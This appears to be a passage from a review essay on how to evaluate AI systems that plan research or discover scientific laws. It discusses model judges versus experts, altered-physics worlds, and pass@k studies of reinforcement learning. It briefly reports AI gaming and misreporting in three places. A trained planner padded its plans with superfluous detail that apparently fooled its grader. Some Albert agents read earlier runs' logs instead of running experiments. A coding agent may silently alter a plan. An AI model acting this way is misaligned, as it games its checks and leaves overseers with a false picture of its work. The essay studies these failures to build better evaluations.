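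Full training raised the score of a smaller planner, Qwen3-4B, from 12.0 to 29.7. Training with a grader that had only the general guidelines, and no rubric for the specific goal, raised it to 20.9, about half the full gain. The guidelines are the same in every field, so this half of the gain could easily carry over to a new one. That gain has some value, since the guidelines cover real virtues such as a well-justified rationale, but a planner could score better in physics without getting any better at choosing physics experiments.

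The medical planner's lead on arXiv goals may also just reflect differences in training. Goel and colleagues suggest that preprints are weaker training material because nobody has reviewed them. They also trained the medical planner for 140 steps and the arXiv planner for 100, choosing each stopping point by validation score.

The measured transfer also depends on which model is the judge. On machine-learning goals, training on medical goals produced 104% of the gain from machine-learning training when GPT-5-Thinking was the judge, 92% with Gemini and 34% with Claude. Claude's figure may be low because Goel and colleagues used Claude's scores on machine-learning goals to guide the development of their method, which could have favoured the machine-learning planner.

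### After step 120

During the machine-learning run, Goel and colleagues compared the training grader's scores with Claude's. Both rose at first, but after about step 120 only the training grader's scores kept rising.

The general guidelines help explain the difference. The early plans most often failed on specific detail, and training fixed much of this. After step 140, only the training grader's scores for detail kept improving. Goel and colleagues read the later plans and found more superfluous details, which they suspect were fooling the grader. The training grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less and less efficient. In each of the three fields, the jury also rated the trained planner worse on efficiency than the untrained one.

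Goel and colleagues therefore used the machine-learning planner from step 100. That was sensible, but stopping when a second judge's scores level off only removes the over-optimisation that this judge can detect. If both models give too much credit for the same thing, both scores will keep rising.

As described at the start, copying reference solutions cut the small planner's score from 12.0 to 3.4. The drop is some evidence against the crudest version of this worry, because it shows that sounding like a research plan is not enough to score well. But the reference solutions were vague summaries, so a grader that mainly rewards detail would also have marked down a planner that imitated them. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the grader rewards substance or mainly detail.

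### What the experts preferred

Switching to human judges changes the grader much more. Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the untrained planner and the machine-learning planner. Three experts assessed each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total.

Experts preferred the trained planner's plan 70% of the time. When all three experts agreed, they preferred it for 31 goals and the other plan for 2. They also thought it addressed the requirements better (77%), was sounder (73%) and would lead to better results (73%). But they preferred it in only 44% of comparisons on whether it was clear how to carry out the plan, and in 36% on feasibility.

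On machine-learning goals, both explanations seem partly right. Training made the plans more rigorous, according to experts who had no part in the reward, but it also made them needlessly complicated. However, the experts judged plans that nobody had carried out, and *The Ideation–Execution Gap* found that such judgements can change a lot once someone does the work.

The study also allows a check on the jury. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

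κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The jury's majority agreed with the experts' majority on 69% of goals. Both usually preferred the trained plan, so they would have agreed on about 56% by chance, and κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.30. A judge that always chose the trained plan would also have agreed with the experts most of the time, but its κ would be 0.

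The individual judges varied widely, with a κ of 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.08 for Claude. The sign of over-optimisation came from Claude's scores, so it is a disagreement between two models. Experts might not have seen the same decline after step 120, but this was not tested because they saw only plans from step 100.

These figures apply to choosing the better plan. The transfer scores come from marking individual rubric items, where the jury's κ with the experts was only about 0.15. The three judges agreed more with one another, with values between 0.37 and 0.40 on machine-learning goals. Adding more model judges may therefore make a jury's scores steadier without bringing them closer to the experts' judgments.

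The experts and the jury disagreed partly because the jury was stricter. It passed less than a third of the items, while the experts passed about three-quarters. Yet training raised the share of satisfied items by similar amounts, 6.0 points according to the experts and 5.8 according to the jury. The jury's estimate of the average gain on machine-learning goals therefore looks trustworthy, even though its individual verdicts do not.

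### No experts outside machine learning

Nobody made the same check in medicine or in the arXiv subjects. The closest substitute is a second test in which the three judges dropped the rubrics and compared whole plans, using instructions like those the experts had. Each planner faced the untrained one on goals from its own field:

| Judge | Machine learning | arXiv | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 62.2% | 55.9% | 60.7% |
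| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 64.8% | 69.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.8% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 64.7% | 50.0% | 52.8% |

The figures are the share of comparisons that the trained planner won. Outside machine learning, the trained planners won about half on average, although the same judges had given them clearly higher rubric scores. Claude marked more rubric items as satisfied after medical training (43.5%, up from 38.8%), but preferred the untrained plan in over 70% of comparisons.

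Claude agreed poorly with the experts on machine-learning goals, so its low figures don't mean that doctors would prefer the untrained plans. But all three judges favoured the trained planner less often outside machine learning than within it. These planners were also tested in the same field they were trained in, which should be easier than transferring to a new field.

The 15% and 17.5% gains show that something carried over from medicine to other fields. Some of it may well be planning skill, but the only evidence that these gains make plans more useful comes from a planner tested in the field it was trained in.

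### Outside benchmarks with one judge

An evaluator can also change who writes the rubrics. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this by testing its planners partly on other teams' benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues were responding to a flaw in existing rubrics. When a model writes the goal and the rubric from the same parts of a paper, some rubric items only repeat the goal. They had a model check whether each item could be inferred from the goal alone, and it judged that 31% of the items for ResearchPlanGen's machine-learning goals and 34% for its arXiv goals could be. A planner can therefore earn credit by restating the goal, though not automatically, because Goel and colleagues' grader also requires specific detail. Restating the goal works equally well in every field, so it could be mistaken for transfer.

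PaperGym takes the question from a paper's goal and background, and bases the rubric on the paper's methods and experiments. This cuts the share of repeated items to 3.7%. Wang and colleagues then trained small Qwen3 models on about 10,000 computer-science papers in two stages. In the first stage, the model learns to match the word-by-word predictions it makes when it can see the rubric. In the second stage, it learns by reinforcement learning, and a frozen copy of the model grades the plans.

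These are the scores of the largest model, Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Imitation of reference plans | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperGym, new methods | 18.7 | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| PaperGym, experimental design | 17.0 | 15.7 | 21.9 |
| ResearchPlanGen, machine learning | 20.3 | 17.9 | 23.5 |
| RubricHub Science | 46.1 | 45.3 | 49.4 |
| ResearchQA | 66.7 | 67.5 | 73.5 |

The model improved on all three outside benchmarks. The largest gain was on ResearchQA, which covers 75 fields, so the benefit extends beyond PaperGym's own questions. Imitation again helped little, and it lowered the score on four of the five benchmarks.

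However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded every answer in this table and had also written the training rubrics. The test therefore used new questions and different rubric writers, but its grader was a model whose choice of criteria had already shaped the training reward. General guidelines borrowed from Goel and colleagues also made up 30% of that reward, so ResearchPlanGen was not a completely independent test. No human experts compared the plans.

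Wang and colleagues point out that graders of different sizes tend to agree, with Qwen3-8B matching the much larger Kimi K2.6 on nearly 80% of rubric verdicts. This agreement is good evidence that the verdicts are repeatable but weaker evidence that they are right, because Goel and colleagues' judges agreed with each other much more than with experts.

### Can a stronger model judge replace the experts?

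If newer models judged research as well as people do, changing the grader would be easy. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they do, using proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

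The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers still felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

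The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. The results also give no sign that a model that does better on other tasks is automatically a better judge of research.

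Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, this consideration drove 42% of the models' explanations. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. This error is relevant to ResearchPlanGen because a planner trained against judges that make it could gain a lot by following the wording of the goal closely.

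The order of the proposals also mattered, changing some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

*TASTE* puts model judges at a disadvantage in some ways. Unlike the researchers, the models could not talk to each other before settling on a score. They also had no rubric based on a finished paper, which is the main advantage that Goel and colleagues gave their graders. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well models compare whole plans than of how well they check a plan against a list. It also covers one young field in which even specialists often disagree.

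### Changing the task and the grader together

A better test would measure every combination of familiar and new tasks with familiar and new graders. Graders differ in strictness, so the evaluator should use each planner's win rate against its untrained version, where 50% means no improvement. Two invented planners show why all four combinations matter:

| Goals and grader | Planner A | Planner B |
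|---|---|---|
| Practised field, training grader | 75% | 75% |
| New field, training grader | 73% | 55% |
| Practised field, independent grader | 54% | 72% |
| New field, independent grader | 53% | 54% |

Judged only by the training grader, planner A seems to generalise almost perfectly and planner B hardly at all. The independent grader's scores show that A mostly learned to satisfy the training grader, while B became a better planner in its own field. A planner with a general skill would have a high win rate in all four rows.

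The independent grader should differ from the training grader in as many ways as possible. At a minimum, it needs new rubrics from a different source and a judge that comes from another model family and was not used to build the data or choose the stopping point. Tong and colleagues partly did this when they tested citation-trained judges on review scores. Before relying on a model judge, an evaluator could check it against reviewers' soundness scores for the 1,099 machine-learning proposals in *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

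Human specialists should then compare a sample of whole plans without knowing which planner wrote them, as experts did to check Faraday's rubric judge. For ResearchPlanGen, the most useful addition would be for machine-learning experts to compare the medical planner's plans with the untrained planner's. This would directly test the 15% gain and, at the original study's scale, would take another 225 hours.

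A simple control could test whether added detail alone raises the grader's scores. Another model would rewrite the untrained planner's plans, adding specifics such as thresholds and software settings without changing the study design. If the rewritten plans scored as well as the trained planner's, the grader would be rewarding detail, and the gain from training would be little evidence of better planning.

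Carrying out the plans is the strongest check because it can catch a weakness that every reader misses. *IdeaTaste* (2026) shows why this check is needed. Experts compared AI proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the real papers on presentation and were furthest behind on expected success. A grader easily swayed by presentation would miss most of that difference.

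*TasteVal* (P-Zero Research, 2026) measures research ability through experimental results. A model gets a fixed research problem, runs a series of experiments and draws conclusions from them. A model that reaches the best human expert's score with half as much computing power for its experiments gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 across eight tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This contrasts sharply with the near-chance results on *TASTE*, but the tasks are very different, because a model running experiments can correct a poor first idea after seeing the results, while one judging proposals has only the text.

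Testing plans by running the experiments also has weaknesses. A strong coding agent may fix a bad plan without reporting the change, so it needs instructions to follow the plan faithfully, as in Scientist World. A planner trained on experimental scores can also learn to exploit how the experiment measures success, so the final test should use different measures from those used in training.

Nobody can run a clinical trial for every medical research plan, but an evaluator could choose drug questions that large randomised trials answered after the planner's training cutoff. Analysts would carry out the observational study each planner designed, using the same hospital records, and the evaluator would compare the estimated effects with the trial's result. The test would need many questions, because a flawed study can come close to the right answer by luck, and only a limited number would qualify.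 But adding detail to a plan would improve its score only if the detail brought the estimate closer to the trial's result.

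## Altered problems where recall gives the wrong answer

Even a perfect grader can't tell from a correct answer whether the system worked it out or remembered it. An evaluator can tell the two apart by changing the problem so that recall gives the wrong answer. Falck and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote ten papers for Faraday, but most tests of this kind use simulated worlds with invented laws of nature.

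### Building an altered world

There are four steps:

1. Choose a known law or mechanism.
2. Change it so that the known version makes wrong predictions.
3. Check that a system can discover the new version from the experiments it is allowed to run.
4. Score both the final theory and the experiments that the system chose.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 laws of physics by changing exponents or operations, for example by turning an addition into a multiplication. The physical constant in each law gets new units so that the equation's units still balance. An easy law has one or two changes and a hard one has up to six. Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three settings. In the simplest, the system sets the inputs and sees the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger apparatus, and the system has to use the known equations for the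 other parts to work out the hidden law.

The third step is easy to neglect. If the old and new laws agree to within measurement error everywhere the system can measure, no investigator could tell them apart, so failure would not be evidence of recall. Zheng and colleagues prove that their tasks are solvable.

For the fourth step, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has agents place particles in a simulated world, watch them move and try to infer the law of motion. In control runs, the simulator places the particles at random instead. The agent still analyses the results, so any difference in its score comes from its choice of experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose for themselves, but open models did about equally well either way.

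### A force that falls with distance to the power 2.5

Suppose that gravity in an invented world follows F = K × m₁ × m₂ / r^2.5, where ordinary gravity has r². The system can choose two masses and the distance between them, and then measure the force. If the force is 100 units at 1 metre, the two laws predict:

| Distance | Inverse-square law | Power of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 m | 82.6 | 78.8 |
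| 2 m | 25 | 17.7 |
| 4 m | 6.25 | 3.13 |
| 10 m | 1 | 0.32 |

A measurement at one distance can't separate the laws, because a suitable constant makes either of them fit. Changing the masses doesn't help either, since both laws predict that doubling one mass doubles the force. The system has to keep the masses fixed and change the distance, and by a lot. Moving from 1 to 1.1 metres produces a difference of only 5%, which noise could easily hide, while at 4 metres the inverse-square prediction is twice the true force. Two measurements then give the exponent:

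exponent = ln(F₁ / F₂) / ln(r₂ / r₁) = ln(100 / 3.125) / ln(4) = 2.5

Checking that the force follows a single power of distance requires a value at a third distance. An inverse-square force that also halves with every additional 3 metres would match the values at 1 and 4 metres exactly, but at 10 metres it would be 0.13 instead of 0.32.

A system that relies on recall might test the masses thoroughly but measure at only one distance, then report Newton's law with an unusual gravitational constant. It might also measure at 4 metres, find half the force that Newton's law predicts, and attribute the difference to instrument error. A reader could tell which of these happened from the system's list of experiments, but not from the final formula alone.

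The same law is harder to find if the system can only time orbits, because it would have to work back from the periods to the force. Moving a satellite to a circular orbit with four times the radius multiplies its period by 8 under the inverse-square law and by about 11.3 under the altered one.

### What current models recover

On *NewtonBench*, GPT-5 found the correct form of the law in 75.9% of tasks, but in 40.3% of those with the hardest laws and the most complex apparatus. Access to a code interpreter helped weak models but slightly hurt strong ones, apparently because the strong models began fitting an equation before exploring enough alternatives.

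*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined why a weaker model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, failed on *NewtonBench* and on a chemistry benchmark. In about a quarter of the failures, it recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. On *NewtonBench*, it more often made claims its own data did not support. Yu and colleagues then had models keep a running record of the evidence for and against each hypothesis. This raised accuracy on *NewtonBench* by up to 19.9% in relative terms over the best alternative method. The record added no knowledge of physics, so some failures must come from how models handle evidence.

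*DiscoverPhysics* has 22 worlds, including one with a fractional-power version of gravity. To pass, an agent must predict the paths of new particles accurately and explain the physics in words. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt, and 50% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, although its predictions were the most accurate of any model. Wiemann and colleagues think the model tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Both models did worst when something important was hidden, such as invisible matter or an extra dimension.

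*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about recall. Huang and colleagues altered the structure of published formulas from 118 problems in six disciplines, for example by adding a term for the energy that seismic waves lose as they travel. The models start with no data and choose what to measure. Huang and colleagues also checked which original formulas each of the 14 models could write down from a list of the variables alone. All the models could recall 11 of the formulas, and none could recall another 46.

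On average, the models recovered the published part of the law in 92% of cases when all of them could recall it, and in 61% when none could. They recovered the complete altered law in 12% to 13% of cases, however familiar the original was. Recall therefore helped with the part that was already in the literature but not with the new part. GPT-6 did much better than average, recovering 42% of the complete laws overall and 39% of those based on formulas that no model could recall.

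One of the altered formulas was the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. All 14 models found the published form, but none found the complete altered law. The models may have simply recalled the published form, or the added term may have been too small to detect. Huang and colleagues limited the noise relative to the law as a whole, so the noise could still have hidden a small term. Running an ordinary equation-fitting program with the same number of measurements would help distinguish between these explanations.

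A system could score low on altered laws simply because finding laws is hard. *SciGame* (2026) addresses this by pairing each real law with an altered version. If a system does well on the real laws but badly on altered ones of similar complexity, recall probably explains the difference.

### Albert's five laboratories

ARIA built a research system called Albert to find out whether language models can infer rules unlike any they have seen. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated laboratories, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five hidden rules that make experiments turn out quite differently from how they would on Earth. Albert has three to six instruments in each laboratory, and up to 24 hours.

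Albert divides the work into roles, all played by the same language model. An explorer makes the first observations. A theorist then proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a director picks one, and a technician carries it out. The cycle repeats until the director submits a theory or time runs out. If the records grow too long, a chronicler summarises them.

| Laboratory | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
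|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | All but one rule | All rules |
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

There were some rules in ecology, physics and genetics that no model found. Even so, scores had risen considerably over the previous six months of model releases.

Rowstron and Chadha gave every model the same roles, instruments and time limit. They isolated the runs from one another because some agents in early runs had read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. Models from two companies counted the rules in each theory, and people checked many of the results. The rules are secret, to keep them out of future training data. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how strange the rules are.

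The scoring is generous in two ways. It counts only the best of three runs in each laboratory. If a model had a 40% chance of finding each of five rules, it would find two in an average run, but the best of three runs would average 2.9. The scoring also doesn't penalise wrong rules, so a theory with three real rules and ten invented ones scores the same as the three real rules alone.

Even so, GPT-5.5's result in chemistry is good evidence of inquiry. The model could not have found all five rules by recalling ordinary chemistry, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct rules. The failures are harder to interpret because there were no laboratories with ordinary rules for comparison. A model that found three of five altered rules in genetics might have done no better with ordinary ones.

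Systems may also fail because they use a budget poorly. In a separate task, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best material it could, and paid for every experiment after the first 15. When the models could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 used about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini 3.1 found better materials, but the Gemini models' optimisation programs were often too large to finish in the time allowed. Neither code nor a memory of earlier strategies automatically helped much.

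### From three examples to a rule

An evaluator can also rule out recall by using problems that have no known answer. Arlt, Duan and colleagues did this in quantum optics in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026).

The experiments combine sources of photon pairs so that the photons reaching the detectors are in a particular entangled state, in which no photon can be described independently of the others. Many of these states come in families. In the GHZ family, for example, either all the photons are in one mode or all are in another, whether there are four, six, eight or more photons. Designing a separate experiment for each number of photons soon takes too much computation. Arlt and colleagues wanted a short computer program that would produce the right design for any number.

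Calculating the state an experiment produces is routine, but finding an experiment that produces a given state is hard. The researchers therefore generated random programs, ran each one at the three smallest sizes and calculated the resulting states, which gave them 56 million examples. They then trained a small language model, with 133 million parameters, to predict the program from the three states. The model was not trained on any physics papers, so it had no published designs to recall.

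Arlt and colleagues then tested the model on 20 families of states that interest physicists. For each family, the model received the states for four, six and eight photons and wrote between 800 and 2,500 candidate programs. The researchers ran these programs at those three sizes and at ten and twelve photons, and calculated how closely each resulting state matched the target.

- For 6 families, the best program was correct at all five sizes. Four of these already had known solutions and two were new.
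- For another 6, the best program matched the three examples but failed at larger sizes.
- For the remaining 8, no program matched all three examples.

The AI model solved all four families with known solutions but only 2 of the 16 without. One of the new solutions covers states in which no two neighbouring particles both point up, and the other comes from a model of magnetism. Nobody knows whether the remaining 14 families can be solved with the equipment allowed, so leaving them unsolved is not necessarily a failure.

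### Why size is a good test

Three examples never determine a rule. The sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the steps grow by one each time. A program could also contain three separate designs, one for each example, and no general pattern.

The larger sizes distinguish these possibilities, because a program that only lists three designs has no design for ten photons, and one with the wrong pattern will produce the wrong state. In one family, the best program was correct up to eight photons, but its larger states were missing terms. A program that is also correct at ten and twelve photons almost certainly contains the structure that repeats as the experiment grows. In every family where the program was correct at ten photons, it was also correct at twelve. The programs are also readable, so a physicist can check whether the repeated step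 makes sense.

Arlt and colleagues picked the best program for each family partly by its results at the two larger sizes, so these sizes were not completely held out, which weakens the test. An exact match is unlikely to be luck, even among 2,500 programs, but a further check at fourteen photons after the choice would have been cleaner.

The programs generalise to larger experiments, but the model writes only one kind of program for one kind of experiment. Gragera Garcés (2026) also notes in *Meta-design* that nobody has yet built the new experiments in a laboratory.

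### Familiar forms and clean data

A system can find an altered exponent of 2.5 by recalling that forces often follow power laws and then fitting the exponent, without inventing anything. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that even their stranger worlds were designed by people and aren't truly novel. Success on an altered law therefore shows that a system followed the measurements instead of a familiar answer, but not that it could come up with a new concept.

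That is still worth knowing, because much of research is finding out which familiar form applies. Evaluators can also make the worlds less familiar, and the results with invisible matter and extra dimensions suggest that current models do worse when they have to work out what exists before they can fit an equation. But all these tests use controlled experiments, so a system could do well in every altered world and still be unable to study patients whose treatment it can't choose.

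Simulated data is also much cleaner than laboratory data. On *NewtonBench*, a noise level of 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%, so a high score there is weak evidence that a system could cope with real instruments. But clean data makes it easier to separate recall from inquiry, because it removes other reasons for failure. Evaluators can then add noise gradually. Huang and colleagues based their noise on the scatter in real data. In one *DiscoverPhysics* world, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50% noise, after designing experiments to reduce its effect. Neither kind of noise reproduces the effects of a badly calibrated instrument or a contaminated sample.

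### Reluctance to contradict physics

A model might fail in an altered world because it reasonably doubts data that contradict a well-established law, and this failure would look like recall. A student who measured an exponent of 2.5 instead of 2 in a real laboratory, for example, should check the equipment before concluding that the law of gravity is wrong.

Warning the model isn't always enough. The instructions in *DiscoverPhysics* state that the laws may differ from our own, but the best model still failed half the worlds in five attempts. Reluctance to depart from familiar physics can't easily explain those failures.

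*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what difference a warning makes. Twelve models were put in a simulated room with balls, boxes and parts for building tools. In 14 versions of the room, one law of physics was different. The models had no task and no hint that anything was unusual. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the law correctly and support every claim with experiments. GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did.

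When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room, it succeeded in 28.6% of runs. The percentages imply 12 discoveries in 42 runs with this help and 7 in 42 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reluctance may be part of the problem, but most runs failed even with the help.

Some models also failed to follow up on what they saw. In one room, a ball started moving by itself while GPT-6-Astra was holding another. GPT-6-Astra postponed its planned test to investigate and found the law. Gemini-3.7-Flash saw a similar movement but carried on with its plan.

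A fifteenth room had ordinary physics. In that room, Yang and colleagues rejected 36.1% of the reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. One model concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball was already moving before the push. Models can therefore be too ready to claim a new law as well as too reluctant. An evaluator who used only altered worlds would miss cases where models are too ready, and might mistake a system that doubts every textbook law for one that follows the evidence.

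## Whether training taught a method or drew out an existing ability

Post-training can raise a research system's score on unseen tasks without teaching it a new method. The base model (the model before post-training) may have learned the method in pretraining but rarely used it. Researchers call it elicitation when training brings out an existing ability. In the dementia example, the base model might propose comparing people who start one drug with people who start another in only one of 20 plans. If it does so in 12 of 20 after training on machine-learning experiments, the plans have improved, but those experiments didn't teach it to make that comparison.

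The difference matters for predicting where gains will stop. If training only brings out what the base model can already do, more of the same training will make the model produce its best work more often but won't improve that work. Further progress would need a better base model or another kind of training.

### Giving the base model more attempts

A common test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

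pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt to 60%, the model becomes much more reliable, but it may not be able to solve anything it couldn't solve before.

The calculation assumes a 5% chance on every problem. A model that always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but its pass@64 is only 5%. Evaluators therefore calculate pass@k separately for each problem and average the results. They make n attempts, count the c successes and use this estimate:

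pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose a group of k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those groups that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no success, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

The test measures which problems a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts. It can't prove that a problem is beyond the model, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts still has about a 94% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

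### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems they can solve. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did extend that range.

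A model can reach the right number by luck, despite bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the base model's answers to the hardest questions it had solved in one set, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on a single attempt from 37.7% to 54.6%, but with 64 attempts the model scored 77.4% both before and after training.

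One reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL* reports that prolonged reinforcement learning on a broader set of tasks finds strategies that base models miss even with extensive sampling. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two ProRL models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question. The later model and its base model both solved 2,388 questions. The later model also solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve.

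Some of those changes are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, it will fail all 4,096 attempts about 37% of the time, so even two identical models would appear to gain and lose questions. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, although the models with and without ProRL both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. But on three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model still solved more at the largest number of attempts shown.

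Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found that much of the earlier evidence for a narrower range was weaker than it looked. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and none did after correction for the number of tests. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of attempts and its trained version in 12.2%.

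Yang then used 1,060 new competition problems and a much higher limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts, but the results did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which training had made the model settle on one wrong answer. For example, a base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

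The results also depend on the training method. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a method that makes known wrong answers less likely beat the base model on two programming benchmarks when each model had 512 attempts, while a standard method did worse than the base model on both. For mathematics and code, most of the gain from standard reinforcement learning seems to be in reliability. The evidence that it must narrow a model's range, or can never extend it, is much weaker.

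### Combining skills the model already has

A model may have every skill a problem needs and still never combine them. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it had learned separately. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning brought no improvement unless the model had first seen some examples of combined problems. After seeing two-part examples, the model learned to solve problems with three to five parts.

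Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward needs at least one success to reinforce. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per problem, more than 99% of those groups contain no success. Qu therefore measures two things before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately:

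- If it can do both, training should mainly improve reliability.
- If it can do the steps but rarely completes a solution, training may teach the combination, provided the model sometimes succeeds.
- If it can't do the steps, it probably needs other teaching first.

In Qu's experiments with small models on artificial tasks, some models that had mastered every step still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training.

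The base model's current score is a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two checkpoints from one model's earlier training. Both checkpoints initially scored 3.5% on artificial arithmetic problems, but the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

Training with help from a teacher can increase the number of problems a model is able to solve. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a small Qwen model solved 57.8% of 90 competition problems within 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 60.0%, or two more problems, and teacher-guided reinforcement learning raised it to 70.0%.

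### Agents that search

Research takes many steps, so studies of agents are more relevant than studies of single answers. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a Qwen model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77.

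Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do. They may be right, but the agent gained only five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On questions that needed two independent searches, the agent also gained five and lost one. Pooling the two groups gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

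The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training questions solved only 73 of the sequential questions. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine that this model couldn't, and failed on only one that it could. The improvement was mostly in how the agent used what it found, rather than in what it searched for, and a research system also needs that skill.

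### Why research plans are harder to test

Almost all of this evidence comes from problems with answers that a program can check. Research plans have no such checker, and a lenient grader can make the test misleading. Suppose the base model never writes a sound plan, but a model judge wrongly passes 2% of its plans. Its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts passes, would be about 73%. The base model would look more capable with more attempts because the judge would have more chances to make a mistake.

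Experts would make fewer such mistakes, but the test needs 64 plans from each of two planners for each of 100 goals, which is 12,800 plans, or 6,400 pairs. At 45 minutes per pair, as in the ResearchPlanGen study, this would take 4,800 hours even with one expert per pair.

This test would be more practical in Scientist World, because experiments score the ideas there. An evaluator could take eight ideas per paper, instead of one, from each of the untrained and fully trained versions of Lu and colleagues' small model, then compare the best idea in each set of eight. If the untrained model's best ideas were about as good as the trained model's, training would mainly have made good ideas more frequent.

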